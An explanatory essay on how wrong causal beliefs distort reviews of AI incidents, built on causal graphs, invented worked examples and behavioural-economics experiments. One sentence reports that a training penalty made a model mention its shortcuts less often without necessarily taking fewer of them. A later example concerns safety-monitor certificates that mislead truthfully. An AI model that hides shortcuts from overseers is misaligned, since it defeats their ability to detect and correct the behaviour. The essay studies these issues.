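# Mistaken causal beliefs about AI systems and the review of AI incidents

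## What a causal model is, and how a wrong one distorts the lessons of a failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or comes close to doing so. Incident review is the work of establishing what happened, what caused it and what should change. Companies, regulators, accident investigators and courts all do some of this work, and members of the public do a rougher version when they read the news.

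All of these people rely on a causal model, meaning their beliefs about which things affect which others, and in what direction. One person may believe that a driver-assistance system makes drivers less watchful, while another believes that watchfulness is a matter of character. Given the same crash file, they may well blame different causes. It is an open question whether mistaken causal models lead people to react too little to AI failures. They could do so when a system has part of its effect by changing how people behave, because reviewers who attribute that behavior only to the people will underestimate the system's role. But AI systems may also be given harder work, where things go wrong more often whoever does it, and an observer who overlooks this will blame the system for harm it did not cause.

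### Causal graphs

A causal model is usually written as a causal graph, a drawing of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B with all else held fixed. No path of arrows may return to its start, but the graph can still represent feedback if each variable is dated. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s for sound reasoning about cause and effect. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, brought it into economics to describe people whose ideas about causes are wrong. The graph can represent a lay person's intuition or a professional's explicit model, as Spiegler (2019) points out in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, and an arrow doesn't specify the size or sign of an effect.

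A causal graph's strong assumptions lie in the arrows it leaves out. In a chain, A → X → Y, A affects Y only through X, so anyone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from A. In a collider, A → X ← Y, A and Y both affect X but not each other. They are unrelated overall but become related among cases that share the same X. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey, illustrates this with a university that admits students either for ability or for their parents' donations. Even if wealth and ability are unrelated in the population, the rich students on campus will be less able on average.

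Incident reviewers work with cases selected because harm occurred. If either of two faults could have caused the harm alone, finding one should lower a reviewer's estimate of the odds that the other was present, but if the harm required both, finding one should raise it. A reviewer who stops looking after finding a sleepy operator has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that sleepiness was enough to cause the harm.

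### Seeing and doing

P(harm | AI) and P(harm | do(AI)) mean different things. The first is the frequency of harm observed in cases where an AI system was in use. The second is the frequency of harm if somebody used the AI system in every case, regardless of what normally decides whether it is used. To calculate the second, one performs what Pearl calls surgery on the graph, deleting every arrow that points into the AI variable and setting that variable to the chosen value, and then works out the probability of harm.

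The two probabilities agree if nothing that influences the use of the AI also influences harm by another route. Where something does, comparing only cases that are alike in it often fixes the problem. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives the exact condition. If a set of variables Z blocks every "back-door" path from X to Y, meaning every path that begins with an arrow into X, then among cases with the same Z, the probability of Y is the same whether we do X or see X. Anyone making a deployment choice (a decision about where, how and under what supervision to use an AI system) needs the "do" probability.

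### Fitting a graph to data

Fitting a model means using data to estimate the strength of each arrow, assuming the arrows are correct. With yes-or-no variables, this only requires counting. Ambuehl and colleagues work through a table of sixteen invented observations from a collider, A → X ← Y. X is present in three quarters of the rows where A or Y is present, and in one quarter of the rows where neither is. Y is unrelated to A and is present in half of the rows whether or not A is present.

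Suppose someone fits the chain A → X → Y to the same rows. She finds X in 75% of the rows with A and 50% of those without it. She finds Y in 60% of the rows with X and 33% of those without it. Her counts are correct, but when she multiplies along the chain, A appears to raise the chance of Y from about 47% to about 53%, when it actually has no effect. More data of the same kind would not help her, because the fault is in the arrows, which she never estimates. The error can also be larger. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such a chain can produce an apparent correlation as high as 0.5 between two uncorrelated variables.

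Spiegler assumes that people keep their causal graph regardless of the data. When their own actions produce the data, a wrong graph and the actions based on it can sustain each other in what he calls a personal equilibrium.

### A tool that makes operators inattentive

Take an invented control room. Operators watch for faults, and on half of the shifts, which a lottery picks, an AI tool watches with them. Operators come to lean on the tool. They are inattentive on 10% of shifts without it and on 40% of shifts with it. Harm follows on 2% of inattentive shifts and 0.2% of attentive ones, whether the tool is on or off. The overall rates of harm are then:

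- without the tool, 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.38%
- with the tool, 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 0.2% = 0.92%

The true graph is the chain tool → inattention → harm. A lottery chose which shifts used the tool, so the difference in harm rates between shifts with and without it equals the tool's causal effect, an increase of 0.54 percentage points.

Suppose the reviewer believes that attention depends only on the operator. Her graph is tool → harm ← inattention, which omits the arrow from tool to inattention. To be fair to the tool, she compares shifts with the same level of attention. The harm rate is 0.2% on attentive shifts and 2% on inattentive ones, with or without the tool. Inattention occurs on 25% of all shifts, so she expects harm on 0.65% of shifts whether or not the tool is used, and she concludes that the tool makes no difference. The case files will seem to support her, because the operator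 was inattentive on 87% of the harmful shifts with the tool (0.80 of the 0.92 percentage points).

Statisticians call this a bad control. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes how adding such a variable to an analysis moves the estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to measure. Here, the tool does its damage through the added variable.

The reviewer can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the tool also catches half of the trouble that inattentive operators would otherwise let through, so that harm follows on only 1% of inattentive shifts when it is on. The rate of harm with the tool is now 0.52%, still above the 0.38% without it. But the reviewer, who assumes that operators are inattentive on 25% of shifts with or without the tool, calculates 0.40% with it and 0.65% without it, and reports that the tool has made the room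 safer. She also overestimates the average rate of harm, at 0.525% when it is really 0.45%. This is an instance of a theorem in Spiegler's 2019 article: a person's estimates are right on average, for every possible body of data, only if her graph has an arrow between every two things that it treats as direct causes of a third.

### An AI system that gets the hard cases

Suppose an AI system and human staff each handle half of a helpline's cases. Half of the AI system's cases are hard, compared with 10% of the staff's. Whether the AI system or the staff handle them, 4% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones end in harm. So 2.5% of the AI system's cases end in harm, compared with 1.3% of the staff's.

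A reviewer who leaves out difficulty and draws the graph as AI → harm will blame the AI system for the 1.2-point gap. The true graph is AI ← difficulty → harm, so the system caused none of the gap. If the reviewer has the system withdrawn, he will expect the overall rate of harm to fall from 1.9% to the staff's 1.3%, but it will stay at 1.9% because the staff will take over the hard cases.

| Invented case | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | True effect of the AI | Effect the reviewer infers |
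|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 0.38% | 0.92% | +0.54 points | none |
| Helpline | 1.3% | 2.5% | none | +1.2 points |

Whether a reviewer should take a variable into account depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal model. Doing so was the mistake in the control room, so the rule "always compare like with like" fails there. On the helpline the mistake was leaving a variable out, so "just compare the rates" fails.

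The control-room mistake is easier to catch, because that reviewer's graph implies that inattention is equally common with and without the tool, and anyone who counts will find 40% against 10%. The helpline graph has only two variables, joined by an arrow, and fits any figures, so nobody will find its error without recording how hard the cases were. Extra arrows do less damage than omissions. Spiegler (2014), in the working version of his 2016 article, observes that a graph which differs from the truth only by having extra arrows never biases beliefs. That holds for someone with unlimited data, who would fit the extra arrow and find its strength to be zero, but a single accident provides far too little data to do this.

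A wrong causal model can hide a real effect, reverse its sign or make a nonexistent effect appear real, depending on which arrow is wrong and on the data. It does not by itself make people react too little. People also make mistakes that do not depend on a wrong model. In a typical experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants see that 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, as did 16 of 20 who did not take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, yet the average participant concludes that the medicine works.

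### Too little compared with what

The benchmark for whether a belief has changed too little is Bayes's rule, the formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks it 20% likely that a system has a dangerous fault, and then learns of a failure that is four times as likely with the fault as without it. Under Bayes's rule, her belief should rise to 50%. She under-reacts in belief if she ends up between 20% and 50%, and over-reacts if she goes to 70%. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) writes the under-reacting belief as λ × prior + (1 − λ) × Bayesian belief, with λ between 0 and 1. A regulator who ends up at 35% has a λ of one half.

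People can update too much or too little relative to this benchmark, depending on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths about a question with even starting odds. Signals that should have made them at least 67% confident moved them too little, while signals that should have left them less than 60% confident moved them too far. They treated the very weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock-index options, where people had real money at stake, so it is probably not just a product of an artificial task. A reader could easily learn too little from a full report on a fatal accident, which is strong evidence about a system, and too much from a news item about a chatbot's blunder,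 which is weak evidence.

*The inference-forecast gap in belief updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2026) reports experiments in which participants under-reacted to signals when they inferred a hidden state, but over-reacted to the same signals when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. A reviewer may therefore under-react to an incident file when asked "Is this system defective?" and over-react to the same file when asked "How many failures should we expect next year?"

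The benchmark for actions compares the true effect on harm, which is the difference between the two "do" probabilities, with the cost of the change. In the original control room, the tool adds 0.54 percentage points to the probability of harm. If a harmful shift costs $100,000, the tool costs $540 a shift in expected harm. A company that saves only $200 a shift by using the tool should withdraw or redesign it, and leaving it unchanged would be under-reaction in action.

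A reaction of any size can also be misdirected, meaning that it targets something other than a cause of the harm. The test is whether the harm would fall if the response were the only change. Withdrawing the AI system from the helpline is drastic and fails this test. Dismissing an inattentive operator from the control room also fails if the successor works with the same tool and is inattentive on the same 40% of shifts. A measure that kept operators alert would pass, because inattention does cause the harm there.

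These failures can occur separately, as the control-room reviewer shows. She counts correctly and weighs every figure as her graph requires. But she gave the missing arrow a probability of zero at the start, and updating by Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Someone who took her graph as given and measured only how far she updates on the evidence would find no error, and the tool would stay in the control room.

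### The three judgements of a review

Incident reviewers rely on causal beliefs when they decide whether an event counts as an AI incident, what caused it, and what to change.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor, report, classify and investigate, and that definitions differ, for instance over whether near misses count. Even with a definition in place, someone has to decide whether an event meets it. The control-room reviewer would classify her harmful shifts as operator error, so they would never enter the AI incident statistics, where a later reviewer might have noticed that inattention rises when the tool is on.

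Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace the causes of incidents through several steps, from the design of a system, through the context in which it runs, to the demands of its task. They ask developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, so that investigators can tell which of these factors applied. Even with these records, investigators start with assumptions. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals, found that each manual embodied a model of how accidents happen, and that the causes an investigation finds reflect that model's assumptions. Because the study examined manuals, it shows more about what they lead investigators to look for than about what any investigator concluded.

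The same study found that the causes an investigation identified typically became the problems to fix, so a mistake about causes would carry over into the remedy. However, *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) starts from earlier findings that cognitive and political biases lead investigations away from the ideal of fixing what they find. A review can identify the right cause and still recommend the wrong remedy because the right one is expensive or belongs to another department. A poor remedy is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers had the wrong causal model.

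## Laboratory tests of a remedy that only hides the symptom

People with a wrong causal model may adopt a useless remedy and keep using it. In Spiegler's best-known example, the "Dieter's Dilemma", a person takes a dietary supplement because she mistakes a symptom of a disease for its cause. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) uses this example to illustrate how people come to value worthless actions by drawing false causal inferences from data. An AI developer can likewise remove a warning sign without fixing the problem. In 2026, a training penalty at Google accidentally made a model mention its shortcuts less often, but not necessarily take fewer of them.

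### How a worthless supplement comes to look useful

The supplement masks the symptom and has no effect on the disease, so the true graph is the collider supplement → symptom ← disease. The person believes it is the chain supplement → symptom → disease.

In a simple version, she has the disease in half of all weeks. The symptom appears exactly when she has the disease and has not taken the supplement. Avoiding the disease for a week is worth 1 to her, and a week's supplement costs 0.4. Suppose she takes it in a quarter of weeks, and that her choice of weeks has nothing to do with her health. Over 800 weeks her diary would look like this:

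| | Weeks | Weeks with the disease | Weeks with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the supplement | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Without the supplement | 600 | 300 | 300 |

She estimates the effect for each of the two arrows in her chain. The symptom appears in 50% of the weeks without the supplement and in none of the weeks with it, so she correctly concludes that the supplement lowers the chance of the symptom by 50 percentage points. She had the disease in all 300 weeks with the symptom and in 100 of the 500 weeks without it, and she takes this 80-point difference to be the effect of the symptom on the disease. She multiplies the two effects, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and believes that the supplement lowers her chance of disease by 40 points, when it actually has no effect on the disease.

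The same calculation works for any frequency p with which she takes the supplement. Among weeks without the symptom, the share with the disease is p/(1 + p), so the perceived benefit is

½ × [1 − p/(1 + p)] = 1/(2(1 + p)).

This is close to 0.5 if she hardly ever takes the supplement and close to 0.25 if she nearly always does. The more often she takes it, the more weeks she spends with the disease but without the symptom, which weakens the correlation that made the supplement look useful.

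If the supplement costs 0.4, its perceived benefit equals its cost when p = 0.25. If she takes it less often than that, it seems worth more than it costs and she takes it more. If she takes it more often, it seems a waste and she cuts back. Her personal equilibrium is therefore a frequency of 0.25, because when she interprets the resulting data through her chain, she sees no reason to change her behavior. She spends an average of 0.1 a week for no benefit. Ambuehl and colleagues note that the cost must be low enough for her to want the supplement at all. In this version, she never takes it if it costs more than 0.5 and always takes it if it costs less than 0.25.

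### Why more experience does not expose the mistake

Another 8,000 weeks would make her more certain of the 50 points and the 80 points, both of which describe her data accurately. She also correctly forecasts how often she will be ill. Based on the chain, she expects the disease in 20% of weeks with the supplement and 60% of weeks without it. At her rate of use, these average out to 50%, the true figure, so she is never surprised by the total number of weeks she spends ill.

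She could find the error by comparing how often she had the disease with and without the supplement. She had it in 100 of the 200 weeks with the supplement and in 300 of the 600 weeks without it, which is 50% either way. She could also look only at the weeks without the symptom. The chain implies that the supplement should make no difference in those weeks, but she had the disease half of the time with it and never without it. Spiegler's model assumes that she does not use such comparisons to question her graph.

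This is a strong assumption, and people do not always behave that way. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) gave people menus of conflicting causal models and found that many readily rejected the ones that contradicted the data. They did well because they only had to notice whether two things were correlated, not how strongly. The dieter could spot her mistake the same way, since her chain predicts a correlation between the supplement and the disease, and there is none.

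However, she has to think of the collider herself, and by then she may be attached to the chain. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) gradually revealed data on more variables to participants, whose final models still depended heavily on the ones they had formed from the first few. Ba, in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, shows theoretically that a wrong model can survive competition with the correct one even when people have infinite data, depending on how well it predicts the outcomes they see in equilibrium and how firmly they believed in such predictions beforehand. The dieter has recorded everything she needs, so her problem also differs from that of some seaweed farmers, who failed to learn because they didn't pay attention to a variable that mattered.

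### A mistake that grows with use

In the Dieter's Dilemma, heavier use makes the remedy look less effective, which limits the waste, but under some other wrong models it makes the remedy look more effective. In the second version of the control room, the AI tool cut the rate of harm on inattentive shifts from 2% to 1%, but it made inattention so much more common that the overall rate of harm rose by 0.14 percentage points.

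The reviewer believes that the tool has no effect on attention, so she credits it with cutting the rate of harm by one percentage point on every inattentive shift, including those where the tool caused the inattention. Operators are inattentive on about 10% of shifts when the company rarely uses the tool and about 40% when it uses the tool almost all the time, so her estimate of the harm prevented overall rises from 0.10 to 0.40 percentage points.

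Suppose a harmful shift costs $100,000 and the tool costs $250 a shift to run. A company that rarely uses the tool will value it at $100 a shift and leave it off. A company that almost always uses it will value it at $400 a shift and leave it on. Both patterns are personal equilibria, and a company could end up in either one depending on how it started. A company that leaves the tool on is under-reacting in its actions, since the tool actually adds $140 a shift in expected harm on top of its running cost.

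### What participants chose

The economists Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang tested Spiegler's theory in an experiment that they wrote up in 2025 but have not published. Ambuehl and colleagues report its main results. Participants spent 100 rounds with a system of three yes-or-no variables. They then gave numerical estimates of how each variable affected the others, including when someone held the remaining variable fixed, and drew a graph of what they thought affected what.

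Ambuehl and Huang altered the system to check whether choices changed as the theory predicts. For example, if the symptom is a less reliable sign of the disease, the supplement should seem less effective and the person should take it less. Suppose that in the simple version the symptom is wrong in 2% of weeks, appearing when it should be absent or the reverse. The equilibrium frequency then falls from 25% to about 15%. If the symptom is wrong in 10% of weeks, the perceived benefit never exceeds 0.32 and the person stops taking the supplement.

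In the experiment, choices moved in the predicted directions but much less than predicted. Ambuehl and Huang found the same pattern in settings that should have made the action more frequent and in settings where the theory allows more than one equilibrium.

Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that randomness in people's choices may explain some of the shortfall. A person in Spiegler's theory always takes the better-looking option, even if the difference is tiny, but real people are less consistent. Suppose someone takes the supplement half of the time when its perceived benefit equals its cost, and 73% of the time when the benefit exceeds the cost by 0.2. If she otherwise reasons exactly like the dieter, she will take it in 43.6% of weeks if the symptom is perfectly reliable and in 40.5% if it is wrong 2% of the time. Her drop is about three points instead of the dieter's ten, although her causal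 model is just as wrong. Weak responses in choices are therefore only mild evidence against the theory, and the evidence from beliefs is more damaging.

### What participants believed

Ambuehl and Huang prove that if people fit a single graph to the data, only the chain can justify a belief that the action works in the Dieter's Dilemma. A graph with a direct arrow from the supplement to the disease, and no other route between them, can't justify it. The disease is equally common with and without the supplement, so the arrow's fitted strength would be zero. Adding the direct arrow to the chain wouldn't justify the belief either, because its fitted strength would exactly cancel the apparent benefit that runs through the symptom.

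But someone who believes in the chain must also believe that the supplement makes no difference once the symptom is held fixed, and participants' answers were inconsistent with that belief.

People might hold the chain in mind and reason badly with it. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Bob Rehder told participants to assume a chain and to treat its middle variable as fixed. The participants still judged the final effect more likely when the first cause was present. Some participants in such studies may be imagining additional routes that the experimenter did not mention. People told that jogging causes both fitness and weight loss, for example, may also think of cycling, which affects both. So the failed test rules out only that people fit a chain and reason with it correctly. They may still have something like a chain in mind and use it loosely.

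Participants might instead have been unsure which graph was right. Someone who gives a 70% chance to the chain and 30% to the collider would average their predictions, and would put the supplement's benefit in the simple version at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Such uncertainty could explain both weak beliefs and weak choices, and would loosen the requirement that the supplement does nothing when the symptom is fixed. Ambuehl and Huang worked out which sets of beliefs could come from some weighted average of graphs, and participants' beliefs failed that test too.

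Even so, people's beliefs were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of graphs than to random answers, measured as the distance between lists of numbers. The theory explains much of what people believed, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

The graphs participants drew did not predict their choices or the beliefs they stated in numbers, but those stated beliefs predicted their choices well. Ambuehl and colleagues summarized early results in slides from September 2025, writing that people form the wrong graph but do not choose in line with it, possibly because they misjudge the strengths of its arrows. The survey that followed gives another reason to be cautious about drawings, since it is unclear whether people who draw graphs understand that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. A company that asked its incident reviewers to sketch the causes of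 a failure might therefore learn little about what they would do next.

### Real effects that look too small

Ambuehl and Huang also compared the effects that participants perceived with the effects in the data they had seen. Many participants perceived effects only about a quarter as large as the real ones. This attenuation can occur even when people correctly identify what causes what.

Ambuehl and colleagues cite a review by the psychologists Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie, who likewise found that people's causal judgements usually change in the right direction, but by too little. For example, people who learn that one sufficient cause was present tend to lower their estimate of the odds of another, but typically not by enough. A reviewer with this habit who found a sensor fault that fully accounted for a crash would remain too suspicious of the software.

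There is too little evidence to treat the figure of a quarter as a constant of human psychology. Few studies have put real and perceived effects on the same numerical scale, since most ask participants to rate the "strength" of a cause from 0 to 100 without defining strength precisely. The kind of data also affects people's estimates. When Rehder gave people variables that could take many values, their average estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the truth, though individuals differed a lot. A yes-or-no observation provides much less information than a graded one. Many incident records contain only yes-or-no data, such as whether a crash happened, so reviewers might judge causes better if they also had graded measurements such as reaction times.

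A reviewer who has the right causal model can still under-react because of attenuation. In the original control room, the tool's expected harm is $540 a shift. A reviewer who drew the correct graph but perceived only a quarter of that harm would estimate it at $135, less than the $200 the tool saves, and would keep the tool.

The same weakness would keep the dieter from ever buying the supplement. The largest benefit she could infer from the chain is 0.5, and a quarter of that is 0.125, well below the supplement's cost of 0.4. But the experiments with the useless medicine showed that people do not reliably shrink false effects to nothing.

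### The study registered in 2026

In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a larger study of 1,080 online participants, to run from May 28 to September 1, 2026. To keep AI systems from answering in place of people, they planned to exclude anyone who correctly stated the number of elements in the largest sporadic simple group, a 54-digit number from abstract algebra. The registry entry contains no results.

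The *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”* called for 80 rounds in each condition. The main analysis of choices would use only the last 30, because people need time to learn and may try an action early on just to see what it does. Ambuehl and Huang also planned a separate high-stakes decision in which experimenting would have no value.

One task, called reverse causality, is the Dieter's Dilemma with abstract variables. Participants choose an action A, then see X, then see the outcome Y. This order is meant to suggest the chain A → X → Y, but in fact Y affects X, and A has no effect on Y.

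In the other main task, confounded choice, participants see a signal X before they choose an action A, and then learn the outcome Y. The signal helps predict the outcome, but the action again has no effect on it. Acting costs less or earns a larger reward when the signal is good, so people tend to act then. Suppose the signal and the outcome are each good half of the time and match on 80% of rounds, and someone acts on 90% of the rounds with a good signal and 10% of the others. She will see good outcomes on 74% of the rounds when she acts and 26% of the rounds when she does not. If she forgets why she acted, she will credit her action with an improvement of 48 percentage points. This is the reverse of the helpline mistake, because she acted when things were already going well and takes credit for the result.

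The plan also includes two comparisons that could help explain the 2025 results. The first is a task with only A and Y, in which participants face real effects of different sizes and have no third variable to misplace. This would show how much people shrink effects when the causal structure is simple and known. For the second, Ambuehl and Huang planned conditions in which the chain is true, using the probabilities that a believer in the chain would have estimated from the false remedy. Someone who fits the chain to data should behave the same way whether the chain is true or false, so a difference would count against the theory even if choices moved in the predicted directions.

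### What is left of the theory

The 2025 results reject the exact account of beliefs, whether people are assumed to fit one graph or average over several. That account's specific numbers, such as the dieter's 25%, are therefore poor forecasts of what people will do.

The results still support the rougher claim that a remedy which hides a symptom can seem to treat the disease, since choices changed in the directions it implies. But other ways of thinking could produce the same changes. A person who dislikes seeing the symptom because it has often come with the disease would also take the supplement less when the symptom became a less reliable sign of the disease. She would not need a causal graph, and the evidence on choices cannot yet distinguish her from the dieter.

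Spiegler's diary arithmetic is still a valid warning about data, whether or not most people treat symptoms as causes. Anyone who interprets the data that way will find support for the false remedy, even in accurate records. A reviewer can guard against this error by comparing the harm itself with and without the remedy, provided that whatever determines when the remedy is used does not also affect the harm.

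The experiment supports attenuation more than wrong causal graphs as an explanation for under-reaction. In the Dieter's Dilemma, a person does too much about the wrong thing by paying for a supplement that cannot help her. Participants who saw real effects at a quarter of their size risked doing too little, and correcting their causal graphs alone would not have fixed that.

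## Experiments on false causal stories that fit the data

The dieter comes up with her wrong graph herself, but someone who reviews an AI failure often starts from another person's explanation, such as a company's account of what went wrong with its own system. That explanation can mislead even if every fact in it is true.

Suppose a company runs a safety monitor on a randomly chosen half of its AI system's jobs. Half of the monitored jobs end safely, and so do half of the unmonitored ones. The company issues a certificate for every monitored job that ends safely. It can then truthfully report that only monitored jobs get certificates and that every certified job ended safely. Both statements follow from the rule for issuing certificates, and the monitor has no effect on safety, but a reader could easily conclude that the company should monitor more jobs.

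Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested whether people believe false causal stories like this one. Participants saw the same pattern under neutral labels, so they could not rely on what they already believed about the subject.

### The data and the stories

Participants saw a table of 16 rows that summarized past observations. Each row recorded a choice of BLUE or GREEN, a symbol Z that was either a triangle or a hash sign, and an outcome Y that was ON or OFF. In the dataset that Charles and Kendall call "Strong", the triangle appears only when the choice is BLUE and the outcome is ON:

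| Choice | Z | Y | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | triangle | ON | 4 |
| BLUE | # | OFF | 4 |
| GREEN | # | ON | 4 |
| GREEN | # | OFF | 4 |

The outcome is ON in four of the eight BLUE rows and four of the eight GREEN rows, so the choice makes no difference. The true graph is the collider choice → Z ← outcome. Charles and Kendall told participants that there were no hidden variables and that their own choices would have the same effects as those in the table, so participants could find the right answer by counting rows.

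Participants used a slider to set d, the frequency with which they would choose BLUE. They earned $1 if the outcome was ON, minus a penalty of ⅔ × (d − ½)² dollars. Since the color has no effect, the best d is one half. Someone who always chose the same color would lose about 17 of the 50 cents she could expect to earn.

Participants made a first choice, read a story, and then chose again. Charles and Kendall presented the story as advice that might or might not be useful. The chain story pointed out that the triangle appears only with BLUE and that Y is always ON when there is a triangle. It ended with advice to choose BLUE more often than GREEN.

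Someone who believes this story will fit the chain choice → Z → outcome. Half of the BLUE rows have a triangle and none of the GREEN rows do. The outcome is ON in all four rows with a triangle and in four of the twelve rows without one. Multiplying along the chain gives the chance that the outcome is ON:

- after BLUE, ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔
- after GREEN, 0 × 1 + 1 × ⅓ = ⅓

The dieter's diary has the same structure, so she would see the same gap of one third if she took her supplement half the time.

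In another story based on the same table, Y is always OFF after BLUE when Z is a hash sign, so one should choose GREEN to counteract this. Its graph is choice → outcome ← Z. Charles and Kendall call it a collider story, but the true graph is also a collider, with Z in the middle. In an earlier version of the paper, Kendall and Charles (2022) called it a "threat" story, which avoids confusing the two.

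Someone who believes the threat story thinks the triangle appears a quarter of the time whatever she chooses. After BLUE, the outcome is ON only with a triangle, so she puts the chance of ON at one quarter. After GREEN, she has to guess what would happen with a triangle, because no GREEN row has one.

| How a participant reads the table | Chance of ON after BLUE | Chance of ON after GREEN | Best frequency of BLUE |
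|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the rows | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Believes the chain story | 2/3 | 1/3 | 75% |
| Believes the threat story | 1/4 | 3/8 to 5/8 | 22% to 41% |

For comparison, some participants read only a recommendation of one color, without an explanation. Some also read a summary with a table of how often each color led to ON and a recommended frequency of 50%. Everyone also saw a "Null" dataset, or a version of it, in which Z was unrelated to the choice and the outcome, so there were no correlations to base a story on.

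### How far the stories moved people

The stories shifted the choices of the 1,527 online participants in the predicted directions. On average, people chose BLUE 18 percentage points more often after the chain story than after the threat story. If everyone had fully believed the story they read, the gap would have been between 34 and 53 points. The response was about a third to a half of the predicted size, similar to the weak responses Ambuehl and Huang found in the Dieter's Dilemma. Charles and Kendall also ran the experiment with 103 university students in London, about two thirds of them at graduate level, who responded much like the online participants.

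The chain story influenced people's choices even where it contradicted a real effect. In another dataset, GREEN led to ON two thirds of the time and BLUE only one third, so it was best to choose BLUE 25% of the time. Many people who read the chain story still chose BLUE more than half of the time. Someone who believed the story completely would choose BLUE 65% of the time and earn 43.5 cents on average instead of 54.2.

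The story did not account for all of the distance from 25%. Participants chose BLUE 33% of the time when Z was irrelevant and they had not yet been offered a story, perhaps because they leaned towards 50%, where there was no penalty. After Charles and Kendall adjusted for this, the chain story still had an effect when participants saw it alone, but no longer had a clear effect when they saw it beside the accurate summary.

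### Explanation or instruction

Every story ended by telling people which color to choose. Ambuehl and colleagues object that these instructions had similar effects when they came without any explanation of the data. Participants may simply have followed the instructions.

Charles and Kendall reply with evidence from the Null dataset, where the pattern the chain story describes is plainly absent. Participants chose BLUE 7 points more often after reading the story with the Strong data than with the Null data. If they were only following instructions, there should have been no difference. Charles and Kendall also excluded everyone who had moved at all towards the chain story in the Null data (47% of the online participants and 27% of the students). The remaining participants responded to the stories in the Strong data much as the full group did.

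Charles and Kendall argue that the bare recommendation succeeded because many people had already found the chain by themselves. A bare recommendation of BLUE also worked 5 points better with the Strong data than with the Null data.

This reply makes a good case that correlations in the data matter, but a weaker case that the explanations do. Before reading any story, participants chose BLUE 57% of the time with the Strong data and 53% with the Null data. About four points of the seven-point difference therefore existed before participants read the chain story, and its explanation may have added only about three.

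Some of the 47% will have moved by chance, since any shift counted, but many seem to have followed advice that the table in front of them contradicted. If reviewers behave similarly, an account of an AI failure that comes with a recommended fix may get much of its influence from the recommendation.

### Stories that participants invented

In a separate experiment, Charles and Kendall gave 201 people the datasets without any story and asked them to write advice for later participants. The writers bid for the right to have their entries shown, and a winner earned 2.5 cents each time a reader rated the advice helpful. About three quarters of the entries on the Strong dataset contained usable advice. Half of those credited the choice of color with an effect it did not have.

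Nearly 15% of all entries stated the chain explicitly. One person wrote that "the only time a triangle appeared was with the Blue choice". Only four people came up with the threat story. With the Null data, a third of the usable advice still favored one color, but almost nobody gave a chain as the reason. Adding a correlated but irrelevant variable raised the share of false advice from a third to a half and gave people an explanation for it.

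The people who wrote chain advice for the Strong dataset seem to have believed it. They mostly followed it themselves, felt more certain than those who had counted correctly, and bid slightly more to share it. Another 401 participants then read the winning entries. Those who read chain advice chose BLUE more often than those who read correct advice, although not every difference between individual entries was statistically significant. Participants rated both kinds of advice as more helpful than a bare recommendation.

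On the dataset where GREEN was better, correct advice brought some readers close to the best choice of 25% BLUE. Chain advice led readers to choose BLUE more often, even though they found the advice less helpful. An honest but mistaken incident report could similarly lead readers to worse choices, and its author's confidence would not reliably indicate whether it was right.

### Believing two stories at once

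When participants read the chain and threat stories together, their average choice fell between the averages for each story alone. This could happen if some participants completely believed one story and the rest completely believed the other. To check, Charles and Kendall asked about 500 participants how likely they thought each causal model was, and 92% gave some weight to both of the models they were comparing. At least one model in every pair was false, and the table on the screen was enough to rule it out. In 40% of cases, the two probabilities added up to more than 100%.

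In the Strong dataset, an accurate summary shown beside the chain story moved the average choice towards 50% but did not clearly remove the story's influence. In an earlier experiment with a larger penalty, Charles and Kendall had shown participants the summary without a competing story, and the participants' average choice of BLUE was 53%. Correct figures may therefore help more if people see them before, or instead of, a persuasive explanation.

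People also gave weight to conflicting stories about familiar subjects. Charles and Kendall showed 200 Democrats and Republicans a chain story and a threat story on each of ten topics, including guns, taxes and antibiotics. In 94% of cases, people gave some weight to both. This is weaker evidence of confusion, because Charles and Kendall asked how often each story applied in the real world, and both could be true at different times or places.

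### Choosing between models that people can check

People did much better against false models in the experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen. In a Zurich laboratory, 414 participants decided how much to invest by following one of two advisers. Each adviser had a causal model linking the investment, the payoff and two colored counters, which participants could study as a graph and in words. In each of the 14 main rounds, one model was right and the other was the same graph with the two counters swapped, so preferring simple or complicated explanations did not help participants choose between them.

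Participants could open any of 18 charts showing whether two variables were correlated, sometimes with a third held fixed. For example, if an adviser believes in the chain investment → red counter → payoff, and a chart shows no correlation between the investment and the red counter, that adviser is almost certainly wrong. Ambuehl and Thysen gave no hints about which charts to open. The median participant opened only four in each round, and most of the charts people opened were ones for which the two models predicted different results.

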